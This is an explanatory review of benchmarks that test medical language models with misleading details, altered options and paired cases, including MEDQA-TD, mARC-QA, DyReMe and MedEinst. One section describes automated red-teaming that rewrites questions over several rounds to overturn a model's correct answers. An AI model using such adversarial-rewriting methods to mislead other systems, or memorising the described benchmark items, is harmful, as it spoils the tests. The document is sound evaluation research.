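GPT-4o wrote the sentences added in MedDistractQA, and they were not tested for whether they would mislead a model. In October 2026, *EXCISE*, by Hong, Son and colleagues, introduced a harder set called MEDQA-TD. The paper is named after its method for blocking a model's attention to a misleading sentence. MEDQA-TD uses the same MedQA questions and the same two types of sentence, but adds a selection step.

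For each wrong option, gpt-oss-120b writes eight candidate sentences of each type, or 24 of each type for a question with three wrong options. The instructions forbid jokes that include a symptom, such as an espresso that sounds louder in the patient's left ear. The same model then discards any candidate that suggests the right answer or fails to suggest the intended wrong one.

Next, gpt-oss-120b acts as the reference model and answers the question once with each remaining candidate. It has to answer immediately, without reasoning first, and Hong and colleagues record the probability it gives to each option. They score each candidate against each wrong option:

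score = log P(wrong option) − log P(right option)

If the model gives the wrong option a probability of 20% and the right one 70%, the score is about −1.25. If a different sentence changes these to 60% and 30%, the score is about 0.69. A positive score means the model now gives the wrong option a higher probability than the right one. The benchmark uses the candidate sentence with the highest score, placed at the end of the case, just before the question.

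One of the winning sentences, added to a question about blood cells, says that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. The right answer is smudge cells, which are typical of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, and one of the wrong options is teardrop cells.

Hong and colleagues tested nine open models on both benchmarks. The table gives the models' losses in percentage points, averaged over the two types of sentence.

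| Model | Baseline accuracy | Loss on MedDistractQA | Loss on MEDQA-TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 77.5% | 7.5 | 20.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical, with reasoning) | 74.6% | 9.1 | 19.5 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 73.3% | 8.1 | 21.4 |
| Phi-4 | 70.9% | 7.5 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 63.4% | 13.1 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 7.2 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 10.3 | 23.8 |
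| Falcon3-10B | 58.4% | 12.1 | 27.0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 51.5% | 12.1 | 22.4 |

For a single type of added sentence, losses on MEDQA-TD range from 19 to 32 points. The models tend to choose the option the sentence suggests rather than simply guessing. Qwen3-8B chose the option suggested by the Bystander sentence on 17.7% of questions when the sentence was absent and on 59.5% when it was present.

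Qwen3-8B appears twice because it can answer with or without reasoning first. Reasoning raised its baseline accuracy by 14 points and cut the accuracy it lost to irrelevant details from 29.7 points to 20.5, a reduction of less than a third. This is better evidence that reasoning helps than o4-mini's good result on BiasMedQA, because it compares the same model with and without reasoning. The two medical models did no better than Phi-4, a general model, so medical training again gave no obvious protection.

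### Why the losses don't measure everyday error

MEDQA-TD is a stress test because it keeps only the most misleading sentence for each question. If each of 24 candidate sentences independently had a 5% chance of misleading the reference model, the benchmark would contain a successful sentence for about 71% of its questions (1 − 0.95²⁴). Real candidates for the same question are not independent, but selecting the most misleading one still exaggerates the effect of a typical sentence.

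Hong and colleagues measured part of the exaggeration that comes from choosing the worst sentence, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They compared a random candidate sentence, a random candidate for the most tempting wrong option, and the sentence that the selection had picked. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 6.1 points at each step. Choosing the worst sentence therefore added roughly 7 to 12 points to the two models' losses, and most of the remaining loss would occur even with a random candidate.

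None of the nine models was used to select the sentences, and each is tested on only one sentence of each type per question. This makes the scores easier to interpret than those of MedFuzz, which repeatedly tries to mislead the same model it scores. A sentence that misleads gpt-oss-120b often misleads other models too, so the weakness seems widespread.

The losses also depend on how strongly the model originally preferred the right answer to the suggested one. Hong and colleagues examined this in questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B had answered correctly. In the quarter of questions where this preference was weakest, the sentence changed 57–78% of answers to the suggested option. In the quarter where it was strongest, the sentence still changed 10–25%.

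All nine models did worst when the added sentence came at the end of the case, scoring 4.1 to 10.5 points lower than when it came at the beginning or in the middle. In the Rotterdam experiment, by contrast, early distracting findings harmed doctors' performance most. But the benchmark places its sentences at the end, and the selection favours those that work well there, which may account for some of the difference.

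Two doctoral students in epidemiology reviewed 100 of the questions, and neither thought any of the added sentences changed the right answer. One thought a clinician might use the added sentence as evidence in one case, and the other thought so in four. The sentences therefore seem as irrelevant as intended, although a review by practising doctors would be more convincing.

All nine models are small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, so their losses of 19 to 32 points can't be applied to those models. MedDistractQA and the Amazon experiment suggest that stronger models lose much less, but neither used sentences selected to be as misleading as possible.

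### Whether using the sentence as a clue is sensible

The main objection to these benchmarks is that they break the exam writers' rule against misleading details. An older NBME item-writing guide says the board's exams include incidental findings but no "red herrings", meaning details intended to lead candidates to a wrong answer. On this view, a model that takes the boy's joke about single-stranded DNA as a hint is using a sensible exam strategy.

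There is good evidence that models use exam technique to answer medical questions. For *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge* (2025), Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues invented an organ, the Glianorex, and had two language models write textbooks and exam questions about it. The models they tested had never seen the textbooks, yet averaged 64%. Two physicians each scored 27%, about what they would get by guessing. When DeepSeek-V3 explained its answers, it sometimes cited exam technique, for example that very specific options "are often correct when other choices are generic". Because language models wrote the questions, their style may have been unusually easy for other models to read, so the gap between models and physicians probably overstates how much exam technique helps on real exams.

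Hong and colleagues also found that models follow helpful hints as readily as misleading ones. When the added sentences hinted at the right option, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 82.2% with Nonliteral sentences and to 86.3% with Bystander sentences. A model that follows hints this way would score well on any exam whose irrelevant details always pointed to the right answer.

However, the behaviour may come from association rather than strategy. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied how irrelevant text changes models' answers outside medicine. They concluded that a model first settles on the class of answer the question calls for, then on a member of that class, and that the surrounding text influences this second choice. In the boy's case, the question calls for a type of viral genome, and the joke names one. The model could then pick single-stranded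 DNA by association, and its mention of a "hint" might be a justification for an answer it was already likely to give.

Two observations fit this explanation better than they fit deliberate exam technique. Vishwanath and colleagues found that telling models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect, though it should have helped a model that was relying on the examiner to include only relevant details. In the parrot question, Llama 3.1 8B described the parrot as a red herring in its written reasoning, then used it as a clue and chose teardrop cells. This is one example from a small model, but it shows that a model can label a detail irrelevant and still base its answer on it.

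Following the hint is a bad habit in a clinic, even if it is sensible in an exam. According to the NBME guide, "real patients often have 'red herrings' among their findings". Cai and colleagues cite a study in which less than 20% of the words in medical conversations were medically significant. Software that drafts notes from recorded consultations may pass some of the other words to a model, with no examiner to remove the misleading parts.

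Exams also contain some irrelevant details. Billings and colleagues describe a question for advanced candidates in which a farmer has asthma. The answer is asthma, not farmer's lung, an allergic disease caused by mouldy hay. A model that treated every detail as a clue would get this question wrong.

Medical exams also test the ability to sort through findings. The older NBME guide describes a question about a kidney disorder in children that senior medical students answered in three formats. When it was a plain factual question, 99% of the strongest students and 90% of the weakest answered correctly. When it described a child with a full set of examination and laboratory findings, those figures were 98% and 66%. These findings were relevant, unlike the details added in MedDistractQA, but the results follow a similar pattern. In MedDistractQA, the models with the most medical knowledge also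 lost the least accuracy when the case became harder to read.

No one yet knows how often such errors would occur in practice. Every sentence added to the questions in MedDistractQA and MEDQA-TD was included because it matches a plausible wrong diagnosis, and most idle remarks in a consultation don't. Neither study gave its altered questions to doctors, so Vishwanath and colleagues did not test their claim that models lack clinicians' ability to filter out irrelevant information. The claim is very likely true for jokes about novels and remarks about parrots.

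## Questions in which the familiar answer is wrong, 2025

The distracting remarks in MedDistractQA and MEDQA-TD, such as one about a parrot or an aunt's fish, don't change the right answer, so a model that always gave the textbook answer would do very well on both. In 2025, several groups wrote questions to detect this habit. Some wrote cases in which one fact rules out the usual answer. Others kept the case but changed the options, either removing the usual answer or setting it against stronger alternatives.

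### mARC-QA: a fact that rules out the stock answer

In one question, a patient takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots and makes bleeding more likely. One of the answer options is a brain bleed, which medical texts often mention together with anticoagulants, but it is wrong because this patient has no brain.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote this question and 99 others for mARC-QA, a test meant to provoke the Einstellung effect in language models. Some questions, including this one, put a familiar cue next to a fact that makes the usual conclusion impossible. Others give a test result close to the threshold at which doctors normally act, but the patient's circumstances make that threshold irrelevant. Just over half of the 100 questions include an option to gather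 more information, for cases that don't yet justify any of the other choices.

In one question about a patient without a brain, GPT-4o answered that an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, could be a sign of bleeding in the skull. Such a patient could never have a normal EEG, and the right answer was to ask about the patient's history first. OpenAI's o1 failed a question about measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb. It answered that the measurement should be repeated and claimed that special cuffs exist for the forehead.

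The missing brain doesn't rule out bleeding inside the skull. A living patient described this way would probably have hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the brain but the surrounding membranes and their blood vessels remain.

Five physicians averaged 66% on mARC-QA. The best models available around the end of 2024 scored lower, with DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Several medical models scored close to zero, well below chance, because their replies went off topic. Those scores are probably a poor measure of their medical knowledge.

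Kim and colleagues also asked each question 15 times, changing only the patient's age, by up to ten days. Even the best models repeated the same wrong answer so often that their consistency was not a good guide to their accuracy.

The physicians' score calls for some caution. At least two of three physicians had judged each question reasonable for a new medical graduate, yet the five who took the test got a third of the answers wrong, and most of them were wrong on 20 of the 100 questions. On those 20, DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine and reliably wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have made the model's answers inconsistent. This is a fair argument about ambiguous questions, but a good model would also be reliably marked wrong if the official answer were wrong. They inspected the eight questions by hand, though, and found no systematic flaw.

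A fixed set of 100 public questions also becomes less useful once models have trained on it. Members of the same group have since introduced MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026, *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*).

### Replacing the right option with "none of the other answers"

Questions like these are slow to write. It is much quicker to replace the familiar answer in an existing question with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the right option. A model that has only learned to associate the question with its original answer will no longer find that answer among the options.

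*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) introduced this version of the test using general exam questions. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, GPT-3.5's score fell from 66% to 9% and o3-mini's from 89% to 65%.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to medicine. They altered 100 MedQA questions, and a clinician found that "None of the other answers" was now correct in 68 of them. Six models then answered the original and altered versions of those 68 questions, writing out their reasoning each time.

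DeepSeek-R1's score fell the least, from 63 correct answers to 57 (92.6% to 83.8%). OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each gave 18 to 25 fewer correct answers, but the article's text and table are inconsistent about which model had which drop. The printed confidence intervals also seem to be based on 74 questions, not 68, so the exact margins of error are uncertain.

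Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that works through the case should do equally well on both versions, because the medical content is the same. They therefore take the drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching. Their argument holds only if choosing "none" is no harder than choosing the right answer when it is listed, and there are good reasons to think it is harder.

When the right answer isn't listed, a model can't simply recognise it and has to produce it unprompted or rule out everything else. Even strong recent models do worse under these conditions. Nananukul and Kejriwal report that GPT-5.6 Luna got 94.7% of MedQA questions right with the options and 76.5% without them.

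A further difficulty is that most medical questions ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, not the only possible one. According to the exam-writing guide *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, "none of the above" is "problematic in items where judgment is involved", because the candidate must compare each option with everything that isn't listed.

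If we removed gout from the options in the knee case, "none" would clearly be right, because the needle-shaped crystals rule out pseudogout. If the question didn't mention the crystals, a candidate could reasonably choose pseudogout as the best remaining option. The clinician's check should have caught questions like that, and it removed 32 of the 100, but it relied on one clinician's judgment.

Models may also have learned to avoid "none". Sánchez Salido and colleagues note that it often appears in exams but is seldom the right answer. GPT-3.5's score of 9% fits this explanation, because a model that had only lost its memorised answer would be expected to guess, and guessing among four options would give 25%.

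The best evidence on this point comes from *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, in which Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU. Accuracy fell sharply when "None of the above" was the right answer but hardly changed when it replaced a wrong option. In an earlier experiment that they cite, students' average score also fell, from 61% to 42%, when "None of the above" was right.

Tam and colleagues then trained a small Llama 3 model to prefer its own correct answers to its wrong ones, using practice questions with "none" as an option. When "none" was right, the model scored 57.7%, compared with 28.5% for a version trained without such questions. Its score on ordinary questions barely changed (63.2% to 63.6%), so it had probably not learned many new facts. Part of the gain came from choosing "none" more often, since accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none" was a wrong option.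 Much of the original loss therefore seems to come from choosing "none" too rarely, at least in this model.

That reluctance could still matter in practice, for example when a doctor asks a model to choose between three diagnoses and the patient has a fourth. A model that picks the least incorrect option, as *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests models may do, would choose one of the three. The problem has probably shrunk but not disappeared. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave a confident answer to 12 of 100 MedQA questions that no longer contained the right option.

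A model can also get full marks for choosing "none" after faulty reasoning, if its mistake leads to an answer that isn't listed. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports that in about 11% of GPT-4o's faulty multiple-choice responses, the model correctly chose "Something else" after incorrect reasoning.

The comparison between models is more useful than the size of the losses because every model faced the same awkward format. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost 6 and 11 questions, while the other four lost at least 18. One plausible reason is that the reasoning models more often work out an answer before turning to the options. Tam and colleagues similarly found the smallest losses in mathematics, where a solver can calculate the answer and see that it isn't among the options.

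### Wrong options from a knowledge graph

Researchers can also leave the right answer in place and make the wrong options more tempting. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) does this using a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a disease and its symptoms. The graph, PrimeKG, contains 17,080 diseases and about four million links.

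DeepSeek-V3 first picks out the medical terms in a question and its right answer, and the program matches each term to an item in the graph. The program then follows links from the question's terms. At each step it keeps the items closest in meaning to the question and its answer, but it never enters the right answer. In the knee case, such a path might lead from a swollen joint to pseudogout. DeepSeek-V3 then uses these paths to write new wrong options, with instructions to make them misleading but clearly incorrect.

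Yang and colleagues tested six models on six question sets. For comparison, they had DeepSeek-V3 write wrong options without the graph. The table gives DeepSeek-V3's accuracy, which fell about as much as the other models' did.

| Question set | Original options | New options, no graph | New options, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.0% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| MedMCQA | 76.9% | 68.6% | 66.2% |
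| MedBullets | 70.2% | 56.6% | 59.6% |
| Lancet | 72.7% | 64.7% | 56.3% |
| NEJM | 75.6% | 61.4% | 59.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 21.7% | 37.6% | 30.1% |
| Average | 67.0% | 59.0% | 56.9% |

The graph made the questions harder on average, but not on MedQA, where five of the six models did worse with options written without it. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, every model did better with the new options than with the originals. The method therefore seems to work best when the original wrong options are weak.

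A loss of 15 to 20 points on MedQA suggests that some of the high scores depend on wrong options that are easy to dismiss. But Yang and colleagues report no check by clinicians, and an option meant to confuse "even experienced clinicians" could sometimes be as good as the official answer. The new options also test something different from mARC-QA, because the familiar answer is still right. The model needs more detailed knowledge to distinguish it from closer alternatives, but doesn't have to depart from its habitual answer.

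### DyReMe: four traps in a patient's message

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, abandoned the exam format. Their system, DyReMe, turns existing cases into messages from patients, mostly in Chinese, and the model has to name the diagnosis without answer options.

The system first searches medical reference pages for a disease that resembles the true one. GPT-4.1 then rewrites the case with one of four traps:

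- The patient suggests the wrong disease.
- The message includes irrelevant medical history.
- It includes irrelevant details of the patient's surroundings or daily life.
- It blurs the difference between the main symptoms and the minor ones.

GPT-4.1 also adapts the language to a particular kind of patient, such as one with little medical knowledge, and inserts a false health rumour about one of the patient's symptoms. A final check tests whether the symptoms are accurate and the trap is effective. If a message fails, the system can revise it up to three times.

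In one case, a patient has bloodshot, painful eyes with more discharge than usual in the mornings. Qwen3-32B correctly diagnosed conjunctivitis. In the rewritten version, the patient adds that a relative once had dacryocystitis, an infection of the tear sac, and wonders whether there is a connection. The model then diagnosed acute dacryocystitis.

Zhang and colleagues scored each model by averaging how often the true diagnosis was its first choice, among its top three and among its top five. GPT-5 fell from 73.8% on the original cases to 67.7%, and DeepSeek-V3 from 72.9% to 65.3%. Qwen2.5-7B fell the most, from 67.9% to 57.9%. DyVal2, an older method that adds details such as weekend walks in the park, lowered GPT-5's score only to 70.7%. This is consistent with the small-talk experiments, in which details that suggested no particular answer harmed strong models relatively little.

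Some of the loss may come from changes to the medical evidence. In one original case, a patient with pneumonia, who has had it before, reports sharp chest pain, rapid and difficult breathing, chills, and phlegm that has increased and changed colour. The rewritten message opens with an itchy rash and says that breathing is occasionally "not very smooth". It omits the pain, the chills, the change in the phlegm and the earlier pneumonia. DeepSeek-V3 diagnosed contact dermatitis, a skin reaction. It missed the cough and the other remaining signs of illness, but a doctor reading the same message would also have had much less reason to suspect pneumonia.

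Three medical doctoral students with clinical experience rated 30 of the rewritten cases for realism and relevance. The average was 3.89 out of 5, close to the 3.97 for a separate group of original cases. The ratings don't show how often a realistic case lacked enough evidence for its official diagnosis.

### Up to five attempts to overturn an answer

In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models with dynamic red-teaming, in which an automated attacker adapts each question to the model's earlier answers, as in MedFuzz. They tested each model on 100 MedQA questions that it had already answered correctly. After at most five rounds, a median of 94% of those answers were wrong. The most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

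The attacker, which runs on OpenAI's o3, chooses from six kinds of change and can combine them. Three appeared in earlier tests: replacing the right option with "none", adding irrelevant remarks, and adding claims that favour a wrong answer. It can also double the number of options or insert an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48°C, along with the option that the text contains false information.

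The remaining method, the most effective, reverses the question. If the original asks for the best follow-up medication, the new version asks which medications are *not* the best. The model must select every other option, and a partly correct selection counts as a failure. This change alone overturned 60% of answers on average. Pan and colleagues see this as evidence of shallow pattern matching, but a model that can identify the right medication could still misinterpret an unusual instruction or leave out one option.

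The 94% is a worst-case figure, like the scores in MedFuzz, because a single failed attempt counts as failing the question. A model that had a 40% chance of failing each attempt, independently of the others, would fail at least one of five attempts on 92% of questions (1 − 0.6⁵).

Two physicians reviewed 100 examples of each of the less predictable changes. They judged 96% of the reversed questions and 97% of those with impossible values to be valid, but only 86% of those with extra options. Faulty questions therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not most.

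### Ignorance or a familiar pattern

A wrong answer on mARC-QA could mean that the model had the knowledge to rule out the stock answer but gave it anyway, or that it lacked that knowledge. Kim and colleagues tried to exclude the second explanation by requiring only basic clinical knowledge, but the physicians' score of 66% makes it hard to assume that such knowledge was always enough. They also acknowledge that they have not yet validated the test as a measure of the Einstellung effect. The test has no second version of each question without the deciding fact, so we can't tell whether that fact affected the model's answer.

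The other methods start from an original question, and Pan and colleagues require the model to answer it correctly, but their changes affect much more than a single finding. Bedi and colleagues change what the model has to do with the options, while DyReMe can alter a case's symptoms, history, tone and order at once. A model may fail the new version because it lacks knowledge the original didn't require, or because the new task is harder or less clear.

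Chen and colleagues built MedEinst from matched pairs because a single wrong answer could be a guess. If a model answers gout for the knee case with rhomboid crystals, it may be a model with little knowledge of either disease. A guess is less likely if the same model correctly diagnoses gout when the crystals are needle-shaped and pseudogout is still among the options.

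## How paired cases with one changed finding are built, 2026

Chen and colleagues made MedEinst's pairs in January 2026 by having language models edit computer-generated patients. This is cheaper than writing cases by hand, but the answer marked correct for each case depends on several programs.

### DDXPlus and its imaginary patients

Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) generated the original patients for *DDXPlus*. The dataset has about 1.3 million patients and covers 49 diseases from a group associated with coughs, sore throats and breathing problems. The disease information comes from Dialogue, a telemedicine company that had compiled it from more than 20,000 medical papers.

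For each patient, a generator picks an age, sex and region, then a disease, then the symptoms and medical history. It draws most findings separately, according to how common each is in people of that age and sex with the disease. In real patients, findings tend to occur together (someone who is badly short of breath is also likely to have a fast heartbeat), but the generator leaves out most of these connections.

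Dialogue's diagnostic program, which the company built to question real patients, then receives all the findings and returns a ranked list of possible diseases. Fansi Tchango and colleagues converted the program's scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, and discarded patients whose disease was missing from the list. The official diagnosis is always the disease the generator started from, which comes first on the program's list for just over 70% of patients.

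For the rest, the program gives some other disease an equal or higher probability. One sample patient is a 79-year-old woman with stabbing chest pain that worsens with exertion. She has had a collapsed lung before, and so have members of her family. Her official diagnosis is another collapsed lung, but the program ranks it last of seven, at 6.0%, and ranks unstable angina, a heart condition, first, at 26.2%. A doctor who commented on the case called the official diagnosis "rare, but possible".

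### From one patient to two cases

Chen and colleagues started with 226,814 DDXPlus cases and made their pairs in four steps:

1. They kept only the cases in which the official diagnosis and its strongest rival were less than 0.5 percentage points apart.
2. A language model turned the patient's findings into a first-person account, which became the control case.
3. A language model picked out the phrase that best separates the official diagnosis from the rival. It replaced this with a finding of similar weight that is typical of the rival, and left every other sentence alone. The result is the trap case, and the rival is its right answer.
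4. Three judge models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) assessed the trap case. Chen and colleagues accepted the pair if at least two of them agreed that the case supported the new diagnosis.

In the third step, the model had to choose both findings from DDXPlus's lists of typical findings and ignore its own medical knowledge, which made it less likely to invent a fact. The 5,383 accepted pairs cover all 49 diseases, and Chen and colleagues have released them under an open licence.

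### A collapsed lung or a clot

Chen and colleagues discuss the pair for case 100473 in the most detail. A 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in deeply. He is short of breath, with a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. He smokes, and both he and at least one of his relatives have had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. The right answer is that he has another pneumothorax.

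In the trap case, one line of his medical history changes from "I have had a spontaneous pneumothorax" to "I have had a deep vein thrombosis (DVT)", a blood clot, usually in the leg. The right answer is now pulmonary embolism, in which a clot travels to the lungs and blocks an artery. The model in the example answered pneumothorax both times.

The new line is good evidence for an embolism, because people who have had one clot are more likely to have another. The man's pain, breathlessness and low oxygen fit a clot in the lungs, but they also fit a collapsed lung. He is still a young male smoker with an affected relative, which makes a collapsed lung more likely. A doctor would worry about an embolism and want a scan before deciding. Pulmonary embolism is a defensible answer to the trap case, but pneumothorax is also plausible.

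Chen and colleagues treat the case as more clear-cut than this. In the reasoning they print from ECR-Agent, their own system for resisting such traps, the past clot "rules out" pneumothorax as the main cause. A past clot makes a new clot more likely, but it doesn't prevent a lung from collapsing. Dialogue's program doesn't treat signs of a clot as decisive either. It gives embolism 9.1% and pneumothorax 7.0% for one DDXPlus patient who has a pulmonary embolism and a swollen calf, a typical sign of DVT.

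ECR-Agent also counted a past pneumothorax in favour of that diagnosis, although the edit had removed it from the patient's history. It also rated pneumothorax less likely because no scan had shown one, though no scan had shown a clot either. The system gave the intended answer, but its reasoning is poor evidence that this is the only good answer.

### What the judges and physicians checked

A model's old answer is a mistake only if the new diagnosis is more likely than the old one. Chen and colleagues' prompt to the judge models names the intended diagnosis and asks only whether the trap case has enough evidence to make it "a plausible and likely diagnosis". A judge could reasonably say yes to pulmonary embolism in case 100473, and might also have said yes to pneumothorax if asked. Naming both diagnoses and asking which was more likely would have been a stricter test.

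All three judges are also among the models that Chen and colleagues tested. This could have given them an advantage, because a pair was less likely to be accepted if a judge couldn't find support for the new diagnosis. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still repeated the control diagnosis in more than half of the pairs whose control case they had solved, so any advantage was limited. When acting as judges, they had probably approved many of the same trap cases. Perhaps they used the evidence only once the prompt named the diagnosis, or perhaps the question given to the judges made it too easy to agree.

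As a more independent check, four experienced physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,500 pairs. They answered yes or no on seven points, including whether both cases were plausible, the diagnoses appropriate and the edit minimal. Chen and colleagues report that 96.1% of the sampled pairs were valid. They revised or removed the others, but nobody checked the remaining 3,883 pairs in this way. If the same share of those are faulty, the benchmark still contains about 150 faulty pairs.

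The physicians agreed with each other well. Chen and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 96% of answers are "yes", two people answering at random in that proportion would agree about 92% of the time. The reported kappa of 0.79 therefore means the physicians agreed about 98% of the time. They must have objected to mostly the same few pairs, which suggests they applied a shared standard rather than just approving everything.

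The 96.1% figure is harder to accept as it stands. Chen and colleagues count a pair as valid only if it passes on all seven points, but the pass rate on one of those points was 94.3%. The share of valid pairs therefore can't be higher than 94.3%, and would be lower if different pairs failed on different points.

The physicians also assessed diagnoses that Chen and colleagues had supplied, and it is easier to accept pulmonary embolism as appropriate than to reach it from the case alone. The review is good evidence that the trap cases are realistic and their official answers reasonable, but weaker evidence that the old answers have become wrong.

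### Control cases that are nearly tied

Chen and colleagues chose near-ties so that "prior probabilities alone cannot distinguish between diagnoses" and a model would have to weigh the patient's findings. But the probabilities in DDXPlus are not prior probabilities, which are how likely each disease is before anyone looks at the patient. Dialogue's program calculates them after receiving all the findings. A near-tie therefore means that the two diagnoses are about equally likely given those findings, by the program's calculation.

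One sample DDXPlus patient, a 66-year-old woman, has a fever, a cough, a sore throat and aching muscles, and has been near someone with similar symptoms. The program assigns 20.8% to her official diagnosis, an ordinary upper respiratory infection, and 20.4% to influenza. These probabilities are close enough for the case to pass MedEinst's filter. A model that answered influenza would be marked wrong, although many doctors would probably give the same answer. Near-ties like this may be one reason the best existing models solved only slightly more than half of MedEinst's control cases.

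The near-tie is more helpful in the trap case because swapping one finding can then change the diagnosis. Suppose pneumothorax and embolism start out equally likely. Suppose also that a past pneumothorax is three times as common in people with a new pneumothorax as in people with an embolism, and that the reverse is true of a past DVT. Removing the past pneumothorax changes the odds to 3:1 in favour of embolism, and adding the past DVT changes them to 9:1. If both ratios were 1.2 instead of three, the final odds would be only 1.44:1, and pneumothorax would still be the right diagnosis 41% of the time.

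The swap therefore works only if the two findings strongly affect the diagnosis, and Dialogue's program seems to give medical history rather little weight. Case 100473 passed the filter, so the program must have rated embolism about as likely as pneumothorax in a young smoker with a previous pneumothorax and an affected relative. Most doctors would strongly suspect a second pneumothorax. The 79-year-old woman had a similar history, and the program still ranked pneumothorax last. So exchanging one item of history for another might do little to separate two diagnoses that the program rates about equally.

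DDXPlus also makes rare diseases much more common than they are in real life. To make sure every disease appeared in the dataset, Fansi Tchango and colleagues raised any yearly rate below 10% to 10%, including the rate for Ebola, one of the 49 diseases. A model that favours common diseases will therefore be wrong more often on these patients than on real ones. This preference is often sensible in a clinic, though Chen and colleagues interpret it as part of the Einstellung effect.

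### Details that come from the questionnaire

Synthetic cases can also contain details that few real patients would mention. The man in case 100473 calls his pain "heartbreaking", rates how quickly it began as 9 out of 10, reports hypoxia, and says he has not left the country in the last four weeks. Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite the DDXPlus records as natural accounts, but the version they print is still a list of questionnaire answers.

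In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) examined how models use findings. They took 500 DDXPlus cases, chose eight findings from each, and gave five small open models every combination of the eight. For each combination, they calculated the model's margin, which is the log probability of a diagnosis minus that of its closest competitor. They looked for findings whose combined effect on the margin was larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. If the margin is 0 with neither of two findings, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both, their interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1.

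Five medical reviewers judged 130 of the strongest effects without knowing which model had produced them. They considered 111 clinically reasonable, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. In all 11 invalid effects, a model misused absent or unrelated findings. In several, a model became more confident of allergic sinusitis, an asthma attack or Guillain-Barré syndrome because the patient had not travelled recently. Liao and colleagues deliberately included many suspicious effects in the sample, so these numbers don't measure how common such mistakes are.

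A disease's name in the family history can also make a model far too confident. In one case of myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, Liao and colleagues deleted the mention of relatives with the same disease. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the same diagnosis, but its margin fell by 9.5, so the odds of myasthenia gravis against its closest competitor fell by a factor of about 13,000 (e^9.5). In another test of this kind, BioMistral's margin fell by 6.1 and its diagnosis changed.

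Case 100473 contains both kinds of detail. The line about travel is probably a minor influence. Even in cases where it had seemed to matter, altering it changed a model's preferences substantially only 11.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% where it had not. The relative's pneumothorax is more of a concern because it puts the name of the wrong diagnosis into the trap case, while the words "pulmonary embolism" appear nowhere.

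A model that answers pneumothorax may therefore be responding to a word in the text, much as Llama 3.1 8B linked a parrot's teardrop-shaped feathers to teardrop cells. Testing the trap case again without mentioning the relative would help distinguish this from the Einstellung effect. The comparison would be imperfect because a family history of pneumothorax, unlike the parrot, is real evidence and should have some influence on the answer.

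Liao and colleagues studied the models' mistakes, not the quality of DDXPlus, so their results don't prove that synthetic cases cause such errors. They also tested two collections of more natural case descriptions, but could classify mistakes at this level of detail only for DDXPlus. Pairing also removes part of the problem, because an odd detail that favours neither diagnosis is present in both cases and should affect them equally. Only a detail that favours the control diagnosis, such as the affected relative, makes the control case easier and the trap case harder.

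### Whether a language model can write the edit

Language models often fail when asked to change a case so that a different answer becomes correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) gave six models 150 MedQA questions and asked each for a small, realistic change that would make a particular wrong option correct. Each model then answered its own edited question. Of 900 attempts, 228 (25.3%) succeeded.

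In one successful edit, the original question asks for the starting dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, for a man who weighs 50 kg. The model doubled his weight, which doubles the dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failed edit, the model changed only the sex of a patient with signs of Crohn's disease, from male to female. In 385 of the 672 failed attempts, the edit left the model's answer unchanged.

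An unchanged answer could mean that the edit was too weak or that the model kept its old answer despite a good edit. The study's results don't show which happened, and no clinician checked the edits. MedEinst's editing task was also easier, because the rival diagnosis was already close and DDXPlus supplied a list of suitable findings. The low success rate therefore can't be used to estimate how many MedEinst pairs are faulty.

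### MamaBench: pairs written by clinicians

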